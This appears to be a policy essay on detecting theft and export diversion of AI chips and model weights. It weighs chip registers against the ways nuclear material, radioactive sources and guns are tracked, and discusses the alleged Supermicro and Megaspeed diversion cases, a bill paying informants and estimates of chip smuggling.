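Supporters of a central register can address the risk of theft by storing less information in one place. The register could hold each chip's serial number and the name of the company responsible for it, while the company keeps the address and rack number in its own files. Anyone offered a second-hand chip could enter its serial number and learn only whether an owner had reported it stolen. The authority running the register could log every search by its own staff.

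Investigators would then have to ask the company for an address, which might delay a visit by a few hours. That delay seems acceptable if it makes the list less dangerous. This arrangement does less to reassure foreign companies, because the government that runs the register could still see how many chips they own.

### The case for partial records

Supporters of partial records would begin with the most valuable chips and the largest buyers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore company accused of diversion, bought more than 136,000 Nvidia processors for $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion from 2023 onwards. BIS can investigate a customer that large without knowing who owns every other chip.

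The average price was about $35,000 per processor, probably including some surrounding equipment. At that price, a company that bought $1 billion of hardware would have nearly 29,000 chips and need about 29 megawatts to run them. BIS could compare its monthly reports and licence files with the buyer's power contracts and leases, then visit the buyers whose figures didn't match. It could get serial numbers from the sellers' packing lists before the visit.

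Informants can reveal facts missing from all these files. A warehouse worker may know that someone has replaced the labels, even if the invoice and customs filing look normal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective and can test many kinds of claims.

Targeted checks depend on officials having some idea of what a suspicious buyer looks like, but smugglers can learn the criteria and split their orders among several companies to avoid suspicion. An authority that visits only suspicious buyers also doesn't find out how often other buyers divert chips, so it should choose some of its visits at random.

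### How authorities track nuclear material, radioactive sources and guns

Plants that handle nuclear material calculate a regular balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

In a country under international safeguards, the national authority reports these figures to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check them. Each balance covers a defined area, such as one plant or part of a plant, so staff can discover a loss there without knowing where all the world's nuclear material is.

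Checking accounts for discrepancies has worked, but slowly. In 2005, a discrepancy in the accounts of the THORP nuclear reprocessing plant in England led staff to look inside a sealed room with a camera. They found that about 83,000 litres of radioactive liquid had leaked into it over months.

Measurement error is a greater problem with nuclear material than with chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant processed 8,000 kg a year and measured it to within 1%, the error could be 80 kg. Chips can be counted individually, so if a count differs from the register by eight, someone miscounted, left out an entry or took eight chips.

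Dangerous radioactive sources, such as those in some medical machines, are more like chips because they are separate objects with serial numbers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has tracked the two most dangerous of five categories of source in a national system since 2009. When holders make, transfer, receive or dispose of a source, they must report it by the end of the next business day. Every January, they compare the system's list with the sources they have.

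The tracking system's threshold could let a buyer gather a dangerous quantity through small purchases. In 2016, the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had set up three fake companies and obtained a real licence for one of them. They altered the licence and persuaded two sellers to agree to supply category 3 radioactive sources. The system would not have tracked any of these sources, but together they would have been dangerous enough for category 2. A chip register with a threshold for each order would have the same weakness unless it added up small purchases.

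US police trace ordinary guns without a central list of owners, because a 1986 law forbids the government from creating one. Manufacturers and dealers keep their own sales records by serial number. When police recover a gun, the federal firearms agency, ATF, contacts the manufacturer, then the wholesaler, then the dealer to identify the first retail buyer. Dealers must answer within 24 hours, and they must send their records to ATF if they go out of business.

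Between 2017 and 2021, ATF identified a buyer in roughly three-quarters of its traces of guns from crimes. A trace usually ends at the first retail sale, though, because federal law doesn't require private sellers to keep records.

The firearms system might suit chips better than either of the others. US exporters already have to keep sales records, though not necessarily serial numbers. Governments could require every seller to record serial numbers, answer a trace request within a day and hand over its records if it goes out of business. Investigators could then trace a recovered chip from company to company without a central list that could be stolen. They would still learn of a diversion only after someone recovered a chip or reported a problem.

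### A balance for 100,000 chips

Chips break, which complicates the balance in a large data centre. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. It attributed 58.7% of them, or about 246, to the processors or their memory. That is equivalent to a yearly fault rate of about 10%:

246 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 10%

At the same rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 10,000 faults a year. Some faults go away after a restart, so the number of replacements would be lower. At the US supercomputing centre's yearly rate of 0.45%, there would be 450 replacements. The number depends on the equipment, how heavily the operator uses it and when staff decide a chip is no longer worth keeping.

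Suppose the data centre is at the high end and receives 10,000 replacements in a year. An employee steals 500 working chips and records them as faulty.

| Entry | Chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opening count | 100,000 | Last year's inspection |
| Replacements received | + 10,000 | Delivery papers |
| Faulty chips returned | − 9,200 | The manufacturer's receipts |
| Chips scrapped | − 300 | Disposal certificates with serial numbers |
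| Chips that should be present | 100,500 | |
| Closing count | 100,000 | This year's inspection |
| Missing | 500 | |

If staff recorded only that 10,000 faulty chips had left and 10,000 new ones had arrived, the closing count would match and nobody would notice that 500 chips had been stolen. At $35,000 each, the stolen chips would be worth $17.5 million.

The failure rate alone wouldn't reveal the theft. If chips failed independently at a known rate of 9.5%, the yearly total would usually be within about 200 of 9,500, and another 500 would stand out. But an operator that knows only that the true rate is between 9% and 11% would expect anything from 9,000 to 11,000 failures. The theft would be much more obvious at a data centre that normally replaces 450 chips a year, because 500 more would more than double the total.

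Staff should compare serial numbers as well as totals. A thief could return 500 old, broken chips from elsewhere and keep the working ones, and the manufacturer's receipts would still show the right total. The scrap certificates also need to confirm that the chips were destroyed, since repair shops in Shenzhen can make some faulty chips usable again.

A data centre can detect and respond to the theft of its chips using its own records and the manufacturer's. It needs complete records of everything that enters or leaves the building, but it doesn't need a register of chips elsewhere.

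### The Supermicro case

The data centre's balance assumes that whoever counts is honest. US prosecutors describe what can happen otherwise in an indictment announced in March 2026. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names the defendants as Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang; and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun.

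Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia, which they call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan. Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. According to the indictment, at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At $35,000 per chip, that would be nearly 15,000 chips.

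Supermicro's own staff apparently noticed something was wrong. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew. The indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

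The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, some for a Supermicro audit in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, then put them on the dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (The Indian Express) reports that in October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice. His plea doesn't prove the case against Liaw or Chang. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them.

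Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro. Asianet Newsable's *SMCI Clears Senior Management In Export Control Investigation* describes a review led by the company's independent directors, which found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. The review also found no evidence of direct sales to known restricted parties, which is compatible with the charges because prosecutors say the servers went through Company-1.

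A register based on owners' reports would probably have included the false story that Company-1 was the user, but it could still have helped. It would have shown an official outside Supermicro the size of the purchases, about 71,000 chips at $35,000 each. Running them all would take around 71 megawatts, and the official could have asked the landlord or the electricity company whether Company-1 had that much capacity. If police later found one of the servers in China, its serial number would also have let them trace it to Company-1.

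A better inspection would have helped more. The dummies didn't work, so an inspector could have picked a few servers at random, had them switched on and checked whether the chips could prove their identity cryptographically. If nearly all the servers in a warehouse were dummies, testing one would probably have been enough.

Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the indictment in the Super Micro case gave new urgency to the Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved a week later.

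### The dispute over Megaspeed's chips

Megaspeed came to investigators' attention without a register. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for possible diversion. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive.

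The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that the joint statement announces no charges. The statement also omits the inspectors' findings, so it does not show where the chips went. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia says it counted the chips.

Other evidence raises questions about how well the sales ban worked. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found the imports after Nvidia said it had cut the company off. The imports don't prove that Megaspeed sent the chips to China. They also don't prove that Nvidia sold the chips directly, since they could have come from a reseller or an earlier order.

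A register with a report for every transfer could have answered that last question, because it would record the supplier and the date of sale. Investigators could also have had the sales history in 2024, without having to request it from Nvidia the following year. The register would not have shown whether the chips were still in Megaspeed's data centres, which would have required repeated checks.

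Earlier information might not have led to faster action. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated national security warnings. If she is right, a more complete register would only have added to the warnings that officials were already slow to act on.

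According to the joint statement, prosecutors charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Investigators had no complete register in any of these cases. The total doesn't show how much smuggling they miss, because it excludes smugglers who leave no trace in company files or customs data.

### Paying people to report smuggling

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay informants for reports of illegal exports. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The House version has sponsors from both parties (Edwards, *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Strengthen AI Chip Export Control Enforcement*, 2025).

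An informant whose original information led to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. The fines would also pay for the programme, so Congress wouldn't have to provide new money.

Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* adds that BIS would have 120 days from enactment to set up a secure reporting platform. The bill would forbid employers to dismiss or harass people who lawfully report violations. It would deny rewards to people who have links to terrorism or are on sanctions lists, and to federal employees for information they found as part of their duties.

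The bill still needed the House's approval after the Senate vote. In November 2026, The Korea Times named three chip bills in the Senate's annual defence bill, and this bill was not one of them.

The model for rewarding reports of chip smuggling is the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for reports of financial crime, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2011. The approach seems well suited to smuggling because large schemes need many helpers. A scheme that uses thousands of dummy servers needs people to build, move and label them, and any of these people could report it.

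However, the reward depends on BIS collecting a fine. A shell company abroad may have no money by the time officials find it, so its employees would have less reason to come forward than those of a large American company. BIS would also need enough staff to meet the 60-day deadline. Investigators still need records, such as invoices and serial numbers, to check whether a tip is true.

### What the smuggling estimates reveal about missing records

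In a 2025 report for CNAS, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of about 140,000. Epoch AI's newer range of 290,000 to 1.6 million is a cumulative total through 2025, and it is measured in H100-equivalents, so a chip more powerful than an H100 counts as more than one. The two ranges therefore don't show how much smuggling grew from one year to the next.

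Researchers can estimate how many chips have been smuggled by starting with known deals and assuming how many more remain hidden. Senator Warner's office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. That gives a minimum of $800 million, or about 23,000 chips at $35,000 each.

| Assumed share of all smuggling that these deals represent | Total chips |
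|---|---|
| 100% | 23,000 |
| 50% | 46,000 |
| 10% | 230,000 |
| 5% | 460,000 |

This is a rough sketch, not the method of either estimate, but it shows that the unknown share can change the answer by a factor of 20 even when everyone agrees on the known deals. A newly discovered case can also change the estimates. In the Supermicro case, the alleged shipments to China during three weeks of 2025 would exceed the low estimate for all of 2024.

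Another way to estimate smuggling is to subtract the chips that lawful owners can account for from the number sold outside China. This needs very accurate records. If companies sold 3 million chips and owners could account for them to within 5%, the error could be up to 150,000 chips, slightly more than the central estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. A half-finished register would therefore do little to narrow the range of estimates.

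The case for a complete register is strong if the goal is to measure total smuggling, but investigators need much less to prove that one company's chips are missing.

### What each task requires

| Task | Records needed | What a complete register would add |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a physical theft of chips | The owner's count, deliveries, returns and scrap | Very little |
| Detect diversion | Large buyers' purchases, and repeated checks that they still have the chips | Small purchases added together, and buyers that nobody suspected |
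| Respond to stolen or diverted chips | Serial numbers, proof of ownership and each seller's records | A faster trace, especially after several resales |
| Detect stolen weights | Logs of access, key use and outgoing traffic | Nothing by itself, because copying doesn't change the count |
| Respond to stolen weights | A list of authorised copies by version, with keys and access records | Little outside the developer's own systems |

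A complete register of chips would help most with diversion, where the owner may be the smuggler and has no reason to report a loss. Even then, it would work only if inspectors or automatic checks regularly compared it with the actual chips. Registering new chips at the factory looks worthwhile because it involves few companies, and governments can do it while they continue to inspect large buyers. They can also look for missing servers before every chip worldwide is registered.

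A developer, by contrast, should try to make its own list of weights complete. It creates the first copy and controls the systems that make most of the others, so the task is manageable. If the list leaves out one old checkpoint, staff may not know after a break-in that a thief could have taken it.

A government register of every copy of a model's weights would be much harder to justify. The entries would change whenever a server started or stopped, and a thief who obtained the list would know which machines to attack. If police find an unfamiliar model on a seized drive, they mainly need someone at each leading developer who can test it for that company's watermarks and compare its weights with known versions, which requires only a short list of contacts.
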